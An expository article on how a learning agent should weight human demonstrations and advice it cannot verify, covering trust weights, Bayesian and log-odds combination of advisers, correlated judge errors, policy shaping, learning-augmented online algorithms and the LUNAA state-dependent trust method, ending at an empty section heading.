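# How far a learning agent should trust demonstrations it cannot verify

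## What does it mean to weight a demonstration by trust?

A machine can learn a task from its own trial and error, from people who already know the task, or from both. When it learns from both, it needs a rule for how much to rely on people's guidance, because people make mistakes and the machine often cannot tell which suggestions are wrong. The rule is usually a number, called a trust weight, that scales the influence of each piece of guidance. Most work on trust weights is in interactive reinforcement learning and imitation learning, but developers also apply the idea when they train language models on human preferences.

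In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) asked 28 people to advise a robot that had to sort objects into two boxes. Both the objects and the box labels were blue or orange, but the right box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense, when it lifted an object. Nobody told the participants the sorting rule, and the matching colours made it easy to guess wrong. Their advice on how to reach and grasp an object was mostly good, but their advice on which box to use was wrong much more often.

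The robot needs state-dependent trust, a weight that can be high for the person's advice about grasping and low for the same person's advice about boxes. No single level of trust suits this adviser, because a robot that obeys in every state misplaces objects, and one that ignores the person has to discover by chance that it must go to an object before it can grasp it.

### The robot's problem as reinforcement learning

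In reinforcement learning, an agent uses numerical rewards to learn which actions to take. The sorting robot's *state* combines what it is carrying (nothing, something heavy or something light) with where its gripper is (at home, at the object or at one of the two boxes), which makes twelve states. Its *actions* are going to the object, grasping, going to a particular box and dropping. The *reward* is +10 for a correctly sorted object and −10 for a wrongly sorted one. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

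A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The robot used Q-learning, a standard method that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate (0.1 for this robot) and γ is a discount factor (0.98) that makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and the robot drops a heavy object into the wrong box, which ends the episode. The Q-value of that drop falls to −1. A drop into the right box would have raised it to +1. The next time the robot carries a heavy object to the right box, the move there gains about 0.1, although it earns no reward of its own. Value seeps backwards like this from the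 end of the task to its beginning, and it takes many episodes to get there.

The learner also has to *explore*. If it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it might never find out how good the others are. Under the ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and the one with the highest Q-value otherwise. Scherf and colleagues set ε to one over the square root of the number of visits to the state, so the robot acts at random half the time after four visits and a tenth of the time after a hundred.

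Human guidance shortens learning by pointing the learner at actions worth trying. Bad guidance can waste moves, and it may also steer the learner away from the experiences that would have exposed the error. Guidance can be bad even when it looks harmless. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in a simple environment without threats, where the rule that an agent on a ladder should go up made learning significantly worse.

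### Four kinds of guidance

"Demonstration" covers several things that a learner has to treat differently. Strictly, a demonstration is a record of states and the actions someone took in them, such as the record of a person steering the robot through a whole sorting run.

Demonstrations often don't record the actions taken. A video of a warehouse worker sorting parcels shows a sequence of states but no motor commands that a robot could copy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, call such records observations and note that privacy rules or the cost of logging can also keep actions out of a dataset. Their learner reconstructs the missing actions from its own exploration, which adds a source of error. When a copied move fails, the worker may have made a mistake, or the learner may have inferred the wrong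 action.

Action advice is a recommendation for the current state, given before the learner acts. The participants in the sorting experiment gave their advice on a tablet. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstrators, who perform the task, from advisers, who only communicate. They also distinguish guidance about future actions from feedback on past ones.

Finally, a person may compare two finished runs and say which is better, without giving instructions for any step. Such a preference is easy to give, but a doubt about it is hard to trace to a specific step. Unlike advice, which applies to a particular state, the preference covers a whole run of grasps, moves and drops.

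### What pure copying inherits

Behavioural cloning, which goes back to work by Dean Pomerleau in 1988, turns demonstrations into a supervised learning problem. The state is the input and the demonstrator's action is the label. Training raises the probability that the policy gives to each label, without using reward.

A demonstrator who sorts by colour when colour has nothing to do with weight puts half the objects in the right box and averages zero reward per object. A perfect clone also averages zero, although a policy that used the robot's own weight sensor would earn 10 every time. With a thousand more demonstrations, the learner would only copy the same wrong habit more exactly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a performance ceiling, because without a reward or other correcting signal, the learner has no way to get past the demonstrator's limits.

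The sorting case has a second problem. The robot's state does not include colour, so to the robot, the demonstrator seems to pick different boxes in the same state for no reason. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) lists such mismatches between the teacher's senses and the robot's among the causes of contradictory training data, along with sensor noise and plain inconsistency.

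### Where the weight enters

A trust weight can act on the learner's next move. When a person advises the sorting robot, the robot rejects the advice and follows its own policy with probability

$$p_{\text{reject}} = \max\,(1 - t_h(s, a_h),\; t_q)$$

where t_h is its trust in the advised action a_h in state s and t_q is its self-confidence, both between 0 and 1. Say self-confidence stands at 0.3. With trust of 0.9 in grasping advice, the robot rejects that advice 30% of the time; with trust of 0.2 in box advice, it rejects 80%. A mistaken weight here changes what the robot experiences, but its Q-values still come from real rewards, so it can recover as long as it goes on trying alternatives.

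The weight can also enter the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For cloning, the weighted loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where π_θ(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action. Setting every w_i to 1 gives ordinary cloning, and setting one to 0 deletes that example. Sirius, a robot system that Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, include in their survey, weights each human intervention by the robot's past reliability at that state. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use a confidence mechanism to choose which loss to train on, an expert-guided one or one based on the learner's own experience.

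Weights in a loss are relative, so lowering trust in a demonstration helps only when there is another signal for the same state, such as reward or a demonstrator who disagrees. If every demonstration in the heavy-object state points to the wrong box, and the policy can set its probabilities for that state separately, then any positive weights lead to the same wrong answer.

When people judge outcomes, the weight sits in the likelihood, the formula that connects an assumed reward to the judgements people would then make. For two outcomes A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), a common choice is

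$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]}}$$

The learner searches for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. The rationality coefficient, β, describes how reliably a rater picks the better option. If option A is better than B by one unit of reward, a rater with β = 3 picks A about 95% of the time, and a rater with β = 1 about 73%. At β = 0 the choice is random and carries no information. A rater with negative β tends to pick the worse option, so the learner should reverse the rater's answers. With β fixed at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis of preference models. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a formalism by Jeon and colleagues that extends the idea beyond comparisons by treating demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set of options.

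### Three senses of "cannot verify"

How much trust is right depends on what stops the learner from checking, and the literature uses "cannot verify" for at least three situations.

In the mildest case, the agent can check advice only after acting on it. The sorting robot cannot tell whether "left box" is right when it hears it, but it finds out when it drops the item. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) presents an algorithm, REPaIR, that uses the reward collected over an episode to decide whether to keep, invert or discard a person's feedback on particular state–action pairs. Trust can start high here and be revised as rewards come in, and a wrong initial weight mostly wastes time. The robot must still disobey sometimes, because if it never tries the other box, it never gets evidence against the advice. An episode's total reward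 also doesn't show which suggestions were good, since three good ones followed by a bad one still end in −10.

In other tasks the learner can check only in some states. Monitored Markov decision processes model this situation formally by adding a "monitor" that either passes the true reward on to the agent or hides it. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human supervisor who goes away, so that the rewards stop arriving although the task has not changed. If even one reward is never observable, no algorithm can guarantee optimal behaviour, so Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst. In their illustration, the agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to a result it will never see, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. It learns to go up. If no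 reward is ever observable, any policy could be optimal, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls this case "hopeless".

An adviser who knows what lies to the left could rescue that agent, but only if the agent has reason to trust the adviser, and that reason has to come from states where the agent could check the advice. Extending that trust to other states is risky. The participants in the sorting experiment would have earned an excellent record on reaching and grasping, but that record would have been a poor guide to their advice about boxes.

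In the third situation, human judgement is itself the standard, so no outside fact will later show whether a judgement was right. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when a definitive ground truth exists, as with a maths answer or executable code, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist for non-verifiable tasks. A reliable rater is then one who is consistent or agrees with other people, rather than one who is right in the way a weight sensor is right, and setting a trust weight partly means choosing whose taste counts.

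Developers already treat verifiable and non-verifiable tasks differently in training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code. For non-verifiable tasks, a second model compares each answer with a fixed reference, and its confidence becomes a Bradley–Terry win rate that serves as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. Robot tasks fall somewhere in between. Whether an object is in the right box is a matter of fact, but Wan and colleagues note that a robot must often infer success from imperfect sensors, and that human verdicts, the labels closest to the intended task, are costly and sometimes inconsistent.

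### From reliability to reliance

Reliability is a property of the source, the probability that it is correct. The trust weight is the learner's working estimate of how much the source's guidance should count, and it can be wrong even when the learner has read the evidence sensibly. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models for such errors in 324 simulated collaborations with known costs. Across 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner or in how that evidence arose, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice as the evidence required, but both choices were the best available in only 86% of the pairs. Models often bought more protection than the evidence justified. In one scenario, six of the seven bought a test of a junior source that cost 0.30 but cut the expected loss by only 0.046. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol,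 chose optimally at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so current systems can do the task, at least when the rules and costs are spelled out.

A learner in the sorting robot's position is not told the rules. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, observe that existing methods typically assume that an adviser's quality is known and constant, and they propose learning it along the way. But a learner needs some competence to do this, so it has to ask whether it could recognize wrong advice as well as whether the advice is right. When the robot meets its first heavy object, its Q-values for both boxes are zero, so it can't learn anything about the adviser by comparing them with the advice.

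Chernova and Veloso built a system almost entirely around the learner's own uncertainty. Their agent asks for a demonstration when a state is unlike any it has seen, or when its classifier cannot choose confidently between actions, and it treats the teacher's answer as correct. This works well with a competent teacher, but the colour-sorters' contradictory box choices would make the agent uncertain about boxes, so it would ask for more help in the states where their help was worst.

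An agent can also be confident where it has no demonstrations to learn from. Chernova and Veloso point out that if the demonstrated states form a ring, many classifiers will be most confident in the empty middle. They therefore also measure the distance to the nearest demonstrated state. Wan and colleagues point out more generally that signals a model computes about itself, such as its uncertainty, describe the model and relate only indirectly to success at the task.

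The sorting robot's rejection rule has one term for trust in the person, t_h, and another for the robot's self-confidence, t_q. Trust varies from state to state, but self-confidence rises with the number of episodes and is the same in every state. A robot that has handled fifty light objects and one heavy one therefore has the same self-confidence with both kinds. Once t_q reaches 1, the robot rejects all advice, good or bad. Scherf and colleagues suggest making self-confidence depend on the state as a next step.

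## How much should a recommendation count when it cannot be checked?

The sorting robot's rejection rule turns a trust value into a chance of disobeying, but it doesn't specify what the value should be. A learner that knows how often a demonstrator is right can use probability theory to calculate it. Learners rarely know that, and a learner with no idea of it can only limit how much harm bad advice does.

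### Known reliability

Suppose a state has four actions, exactly one of which is best. The demonstrator recommends the best action with probability p and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, so it recommends each of those with probability (1 − p)/3.

Suppose the demonstrator recommends action a, and the learner wants to compare it with some other action b. If a is best, the chance of hearing this recommendation was p. If b is best, the chance was (1 − p)/3. Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its earlier odds by the ratio of the two:

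$$\frac{P(a \text{ best} \mid \text{advice})}{P(b \text{ best} \mid \text{advice})} = \frac{P(a \text{ best})}{P(b \text{ best})} \times \frac{3p}{1-p}$$

With k actions, k − 1 takes the place of 3.

At p = 0.25 the factor is 1, and the recommendation carries no information, because picking at random from the four actions would do just as well. At p = 0.9 the factor is 27. At p = 0.1 it is 1/3, so the recommendation is evidence against the action. A learner with no other information should then pick one of the other three actions, each of which has a 30% chance of being best, compared with 10% for the recommended one.

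Now suppose the learner's own experience favours b over a by 4 to 1. It should follow the advice only if 3p/(1 − p) is greater than 4, which means p above 4/7, or about 0.57. A demonstrator who is right half the time does twice as well as chance and should still lose the argument. One who is right 90% of the time should win it, at 27 to 4. (This treats both mistakes as equally costly. If taking a wrongly could break the robot's gripper, the learner should ask for better odds.)

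The factor also depends on which mistakes the demonstrator makes. If every mistake is to choose the same tempting action, a recommendation of that action at p = 0.9 counts for a factor of 9 rather than 27. The people who sorted by colour probably made this kind of mistake.

### What an average hides

Suppose the demonstrator's reliability p is 0.9 in nine states and 0.1 in a tenth. A learner that visits all ten equally often and keeps a single estimate of p will arrive at 0.82, so it multiplies the odds in favour of any recommended action by about 13.7. If its own evidence is 4 to 1 against the recommended action in each state, it follows the advice everywhere, which is correct in nine states. In the tenth, the true factor is 1/3, so the odds are 12 to 1 against the recommended action, but the learner puts them at more than 3 to 1 in favour.

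The average does some harm in the good states too. If the learner's own evidence there favours another action by 20 to 1, it should still follow the advice, which is worth a factor of 27, but it doesn't because it values the advice at only 13.7. The average also depends on how often the learner visits each state. If it spends half its time in the tenth state, the average drops to 0.5 and the factor to 3. When its own evidence is 4 to 1 against the advice, the learner then ignores the demonstrator in all ten states, even though the advice is good in nine of them.

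The figure of 0.82 would be right for a learner that could not tell the ten states apart, but a learner that can see which state it is in makes a mistake by still using it. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) uses a similar case in a proof about forecasts. A risky action succeeds with a fixed probability, and a forecaster reports that probability every time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they never help the agent decide when to take the risk. An agent that knew each outcome in advance could take the risk only when it would succeed.

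### Several advisers

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a learner can add up independent recommendations like weighted votes. With two options, an adviser of reliability p gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the learner picks the option with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided the advisers err independently and the two options start out equally likely.

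An adviser with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and one with p = 0.6 gets 0.41, so outvoting the stronger adviser takes six of the weaker ones. At p = 0.5 the weight is zero, and below that it is negative, so a vote for one option counts towards the other. With four actions the weight becomes ln(3p/(1 − p)), and three of the weaker advisers can outvote the stronger one if they all recommend the same action. Their agreement is stronger evidence when there are more wrong actions to choose from, because advisers who make independent mistakes are less likely to choose the same one.

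The rule is fragile when the learner has to estimate p. An adviser who has been right all three times has an estimated reliability of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a milder weight, the estimated reliability minus one half, which stays finite but can't make full use of a single outstanding expert.

Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, built the Bayesian rule into CLUE, a learner for one-step decisions. CLUE starts each adviser with one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one, so an adviser who has been right three times out of three gets an estimated reliability, p, of 0.8. It judges later advice against its own value estimates, which are poor early in training. The paper's formula gives each action the adviser did not recommend the full weight 1 − p, which is an error because the text describes mistakes as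 spread evenly over the wrong actions. With eight actions and p = 0.9, the formula as printed would make the recommended action 56% likely to be best instead of 90%.

Love and colleagues tested CLUE in 100 randomly generated environments with 1,024 states and eight actions each. One panel had seven simulated advisers with reliabilities from 0 to 1. CLUE learned faster with this mixed panel than with a single adviser who was always right. It ranked all seven correctly, though its estimates were less extreme than the true values, at 0.82 for the perfect adviser and 0.11 for the one who was always wrong. The simulation made CLUE's task easier because each adviser was equally reliable in every state and made mistakes independently of the others.

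### Shared mistakes

Suppose three advisers with p = 0.9 all recommend the same one of four actions. If their errors are independent, the combined factor is 27³, or 19,683. If two of them are only repeating the third, the factor is 27, the same as for one adviser. Errors can also be correlated without any copying. The colour-sorters all saw the same misleading labels, so a dozen of them would tell the robot little more than one would.

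Some of the best measurements of shared error come from language models used as judges, because researchers can put the same questions to many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts a correlation φ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

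$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their judgments were independent.

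Kohli tried established methods of reweighting the votes, including weighting by accuracy, but they closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. A log-odds weight corrects for how often an adviser is wrong, but not for whether the others are wrong at the same time.

Some of Kohli's "errors" are judgements on ambiguous sentences, where the models may share a reading that differs from that of most annotators. That explanation fits the results of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) less well, since it used multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

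More capable advisers do not seem to solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, saw the same among current high-accuracy judges, including judges from different companies. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes the judges share and to choose a voting method before applying it to new cases. A learning agent would have to draw its trusted examples from states where it can check the outcome.

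### Policy shaping

Repeated feedback from one person raises the same problem. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed Advise, an algorithm for a learner that receives "right" or "wrong" labels on actions it has just taken. Advise treats these labels as evidence about which action is best, whereas earlier methods mostly converted them into extra reward. It needs a single parameter, C, the probability that a label is correct.

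For each action in a state, let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If only one action is best, the probability that it is a is proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j}$$

Between two actions, each net label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C). This is the same log-odds rule, applied to labels instead of advisers. Advise then multiplies the resulting probabilities by those from the learner's own experience and rescales the products to add up to 1.

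Suppose the sorting robot is holding a heavy object, its own experience favours the right-hand box by 4 to 1, and C is 0.8. One "right" label for the left-hand box multiplies the odds in that box's favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which cancels the robot's evidence. Two such labels multiply the odds by 16, so the robot picks the left-hand box with probability 0.8. Three multiply them by 64, which raises the probability to 0.94.

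Multiplying the odds with each label is sound if the labels' errors are independent. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors occur in communicating it to the learner, as when someone presses the wrong button. But a person who wrongly believes that colour decides the box will give the same mistaken label every time. Ten of those labels multiply the odds by about a million, although they provide no more information than one.

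Griffith and colleagues tested their method, Advise, against three rivals on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the same learner without feedback. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best rival scores were 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half the actions and got 80% of the labels right, Advise still led in Frogger, but a rival beat it in Pac-Man by 0.25 to 0.13. More impressively, Advise's lowest score in eight tests was −0.01, barely worse than learning without feedback, while one rival scored as low as −2.87.

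A wrong estimate of C did less harm than one might expect. When the true C was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the learner nearly ignore its teacher and perform no better than if it had learned alone. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, where labels were plentiful, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a worse final policy when feedback is rare. Because C is one number for the whole task, it hides a bad tenth state, as the average of 0.82 does. Estimating reliability for each state requires other methods.

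### Unknown reliability

All these rules need a value for p. A learner with no record of the demonstrator could use a flat prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, but it would still be trusting the demonstrator a fair amount. The average p would be 0.5, which gives a factor of 3 in favour of whatever the demonstrator recommends when there are four actions, and a factor of 7 with CLUE's eight.

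Computer scientists who study online algorithms, which have to act before they know what comes next, avoid the prior altogether. They ask for two guarantees. *Consistency* is the worst ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest possible cost when the advice is perfect, and *robustness* is the worst ratio when the advice can be anything at all. (Consistency in this sense has nothing to do with Griffith's C.)

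The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs b, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for b − 1 days and then buy, which never costs more than twice what the skier would have spent knowing the season's length.

In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024; full version of a 2018 conference paper) give the skier a forecast of unknown quality. Following it completely is optimal when it is right, but the loss can be unlimited when it is wrong. With b = 100, a skier who is told the season will last five days and keeps renting for 1,000 days pays ten times what buying skis at the start would have cost.

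Their solution has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ. This gives the forecast some weight while limiting the loss if it is wrong. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, a skier who is told to expect a long season buys on day 50 and spends 149 in total. That is about 1.5 times the minimum cost of 100 if the season is long, but about 3 times the minimum of 50 if it ends that day. In general, the ratio of the skier's cost to the minimum is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ whatever happens.

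| λ | Cost ratio if the forecast is right | Cost ratio at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

A smaller λ means more trust, and at λ = 1 the forecast makes no difference. No fixed plan can improve one of these guarantees without worsening the other, but picking the buying day at random improves both on average. At λ = 0.5, the randomized method of Kumar and colleagues guarantees expected ratios of about 1.27 and 2.6. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) extends the 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ pattern to forecasts that give a probability for each season length.

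The trade-off doesn't determine which λ the skier should pick. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) assume that the forecast is on the correct side of b with a known probability Q, and they find the λ that gives the lowest bound on expected cost. For Q = 0.9, it is about 0.28, with an expected ratio of at most 1.35. For Q = 0.99, it is about 0.10, with a ratio of at most 1.10. Even when the forecaster is right 99 times in 100, the skier should not trust the forecast completely, because a wrong one could be so expensive.

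To get these figures, Benomar and Perchet change the plan so that a skier who hears a short forecast buys at the break-even point instead of waiting until b/λ. This makes small forecast errors costly. If the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 101, the skier rents for 100 days and then buys, for a total of about 200. Under the original plan with λ = 0.5, the skier would have kept renting and paid 101. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) points out more generally that the best possible pair of guarantees may not cover small errors, which are the kind most advisers make.

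### From one decision to many

Unlike the skier, who makes one purchase, a robot makes a series of moves, and a bad one changes the state from which it makes the next. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies this case for a learner with two policies, an untrusted one that may be excellent or terrible and a baseline with a proven limit on how badly it can perform. At each step the learner moves from the baseline's action towards the advised action, but no further than a trust budget allows.

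If the untrusted policy supplies only actions, the budget for moving from the baseline's action toward the advised one is a fixed fraction λ of the distance between them. A larger λ means more trust here, whereas in ski rental it means less. If the baseline would set a motor to 2 and the advice is 10, λ = 0.25 gives a setting of 4. The learner then loses some performance at every step, through caution when the advice is perfect and through trust when it is bad. Li and colleagues prove that no choice of λ lets this method avoid the trade-off.

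The picture changes if the adviser also supplies Q-values, which here predict the total future cost of each action. After each step the learner can compare the prediction with the cost that arrived plus the new prediction for what remains. When costs keep coming in above the predictions, the budget shrinks:

$$R_t = \max\left(0,\; \eta_t - \frac{\beta}{L_Q}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\delta_s\right)$$

Here η is the distance between the two actions, each δ is the prediction's shortfall at one step, β sets how strongly the learner reacts, and L_Q is a scaling constant. In the motor example, η is 8. If the accumulated penalty is 5, the budget is 3 and the setting is 5. Once the penalty reaches 8, the learner returns to the baseline. With a suitable β, this method matches the optimum when the advice is perfect. Otherwise, its cost ratio exceeds the baseline's guarantee by at most an amount that shrinks to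 zero as the task gets longer.

So an adviser who says what will happen is much more useful than one who only says what to do, because the learner can check predictions. The result depends on the baseline policy, which must also be able to recover from disturbances. A robot that has just started learning has no such policy, and no policy can recover from some mistakes, such as breaking the gripper.

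Later work also adjusts trust during the task. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) resets the weight on the advice at every step by choosing the most cautious action that still meets its performance guarantee relative to that advice.

Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) present a simpler method in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*. Their algorithm receives a recommended action at every step, follows it blindly with probability τ and otherwise ignores it, much as the sorting robot does when it rejects advice at random. One test problem is caching, where a computer must decide which item to drop from a full memory. For a memory of 100 items, the method guarantees a cost ratio of about 10.4 without guidance. With τ = 0.5, the guarantee improves to 4 if the guidance is perfect and worsens to 20.7 if it is as bad as possible.

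These guarantees hold over every stretch of the task, so they still apply if the adviser gets better or worse halfway through. But in the model, each recommendation is good or bad at random, independently of the others. This doesn't describe a demonstrator who is always wrong in the same state, and Dallot and colleagues list the assumption among the model's limitations.

Persistent error also limits what any algorithm can guarantee. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers learners that get only comparisons from imperfect sources. If the total error of the sources can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, no method can guarantee that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero, however much data the learner collects.

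A learner that sees rewards can do better. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) shows how to limit the harm from bad advice to the states and actions where the advice is bad. The learner starts with a predicted Q-value for every action in every state. As rewards come in, it works out a range in which each true value must lie and corrects predictions that fall outside it. Predictions that are too high get corrected because the learner tries the overrated action and receives less reward than predicted. The dangerous error is a prediction that is too low for the best action, since the learner might then never try it. To guard against this, the learner spends an initial share λ of its time exploring.

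In the simplest version there is one state, and the learner chooses among A actions T times. Its regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action, is on the order of √(AT/λ) if the predictions are arbitrary. If they do not underrate the best action, the order is √(GT) + √(λAT), where G is the number of inferior actions whose predicted value is at least the best action's true value. With A = 100, T = 1,000,000, λ = 0.01 and G = 4, and ignoring constants and logarithms, good predictions reduce the regret from 10,000 without predictions to about 3,000, while arbitrary predictions could raise it to 100,000.

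With many states, the part of the regret that comes from overrated actions depends on the total number of such actions across all states, so a demonstrator whose predictions are wrong in one state out of ten does limited harm in the other nine. To prove this, Golowich and Moitra had to replace the single exploration period with a separate one for each state, whose end depends on what the learner has found out there.

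## How can an agent find the states where a demonstrator is unreliable?

Most people who help a robot tell it what to do but don't give it Q-values it could check, so the robot has to look for signs of error in how they give advice and in what happens afterwards. In each state, Scherf and colleagues' algorithm for the sorting robot, LUNAA ("learning from unreliable action advice"), checks whether the person keeps giving the same advice, how well things went when they gave it, and whether they hesitated.

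### Trust in a single state

LUNAA measures consistency from the last ten actions the person recommended in a state. If the latest recommendation makes up a share f of that record, its consistency is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; \frac{f - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

If a demonstrator has said "up" nine times out of ten, "up" scores 0.8. An action they have named half the time or less scores zero.

The next score, which Scherf and colleagues call retrospective optimality, depends on reward. For each state and recommended action, LUNAA remembers the highest total reward of any episode in which the person gave that advice, and rescales it:

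$$o(s,a_h) = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a_h) - \min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max} - \min R_{\max}}$$

The minimum and maximum cover all the recommendations so far. Using the best episode instead of the average keeps later mistakes from lowering the score of good early advice. For example, "Go to the object" gets the highest score as soon as one episode that includes it ends in the right box, however many others end in the wrong one. But the formula divides zero by zero until two of these totals differ, so the agent can't use this signal before then.

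The behavioural score, b, is 1 for a quick answer and falls to 0 as the response time approaches an upper limit. LUNAA averages b over recent recommendations. The trust weight t_h is the smallest of c, o and b, so one low score lowers trust.

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in a simulated grid of 20 cells. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, -100 for stepping into a fire, and -1 for any other move. An episode stops after 15 moves. A simulated adviser recommends the best move in every cell except one, where it recommends a different move instead of moving right.

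Suppose the agent is in the bad cell and seven of the last ten recommendations there were "up". Consistency is then 0.4. The best episode with that advice ran out of moves and totalled −15. The best totals for all recommendations range from −105 to 95, so o is 90/200, or 0.45. If the adviser takes 2.5 seconds to answer and the limits are 1.5 and 5.5 seconds, b is 0.75. Trust is the smallest of the three values, 0.4.

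Self-confidence, t_q, starts at zero and, from a chosen episode onwards, rises by a fixed amount each episode. When it is 0.2, the agent rejects the advice with probability max(1 − 0.4, 0.2) = 0.6. Once self-confidence exceeds 0.6, the probability of rejection equals self-confidence.

LUNAA also keeps a tally of past recommendations, which it uses to predict the person's advice when they are silent. It follows the prediction with probability 1 − β, where β = max(1 − t_h, t_q), and otherwise acts on its own Q-values with some random exploration. (One equation in the paper swaps these probabilities, which would make the agent copy the person most when it trusted them least. The pseudocode has them the right way round.)

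Suppose the adviser says "up" every time and never hesitates. Consistency and the behavioural score are both 1. If one episode with this advice still reached the goal after a two-move detour, for a total of 93, then o is 0.99. Trust is also 0.99, and the agent rejects the advice only 20% of the time, the rate set by its self-confidence. The advice may score this high even when the agent refuses it, because the pseudocode records a recommendation before the agent decides whether to obey. An agent that refuses bad advice and then reaches the goal therefore credits the advice with the success.

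### One bad cell

Scherf and colleagues repeated each gridworld experiment 100 times, with advice during the first 20 episodes. They compared LUNAA with a schedule that shifts from the person's advice to the agent's own policy at the same pace in every state. When the adviser chose a wrong move at random on each visit to the bad cell, LUNAA learned significantly faster than the schedule, and faster than an agent without advice, using only consistency and retrospective optimality.

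When the adviser always said "up" in the bad cell, those two signals gave no detectable advantage over the schedule (p = 0.605). Agents using either method also learned more slowly than the agent without advice, even though the advice was correct in every other cell.

Adding the behavioural signal made LUNAA the fastest learner in this case as well. But here the experimenters simulated the hesitation by giving wrong advice a certainty score between 0 and 0.2 and correct advice one between 0.8 and 1, apart from errors 5% of the time. When they made half of the correct advice look hesitant, the agent still learned faster than it would have alone, but when they made half of the wrong advice look confident, it learned more slowly. The method still helps when people often hesitate over correct advice, but it depends on them hesitating when they are wrong.

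### Do people hesitate when they are wrong?

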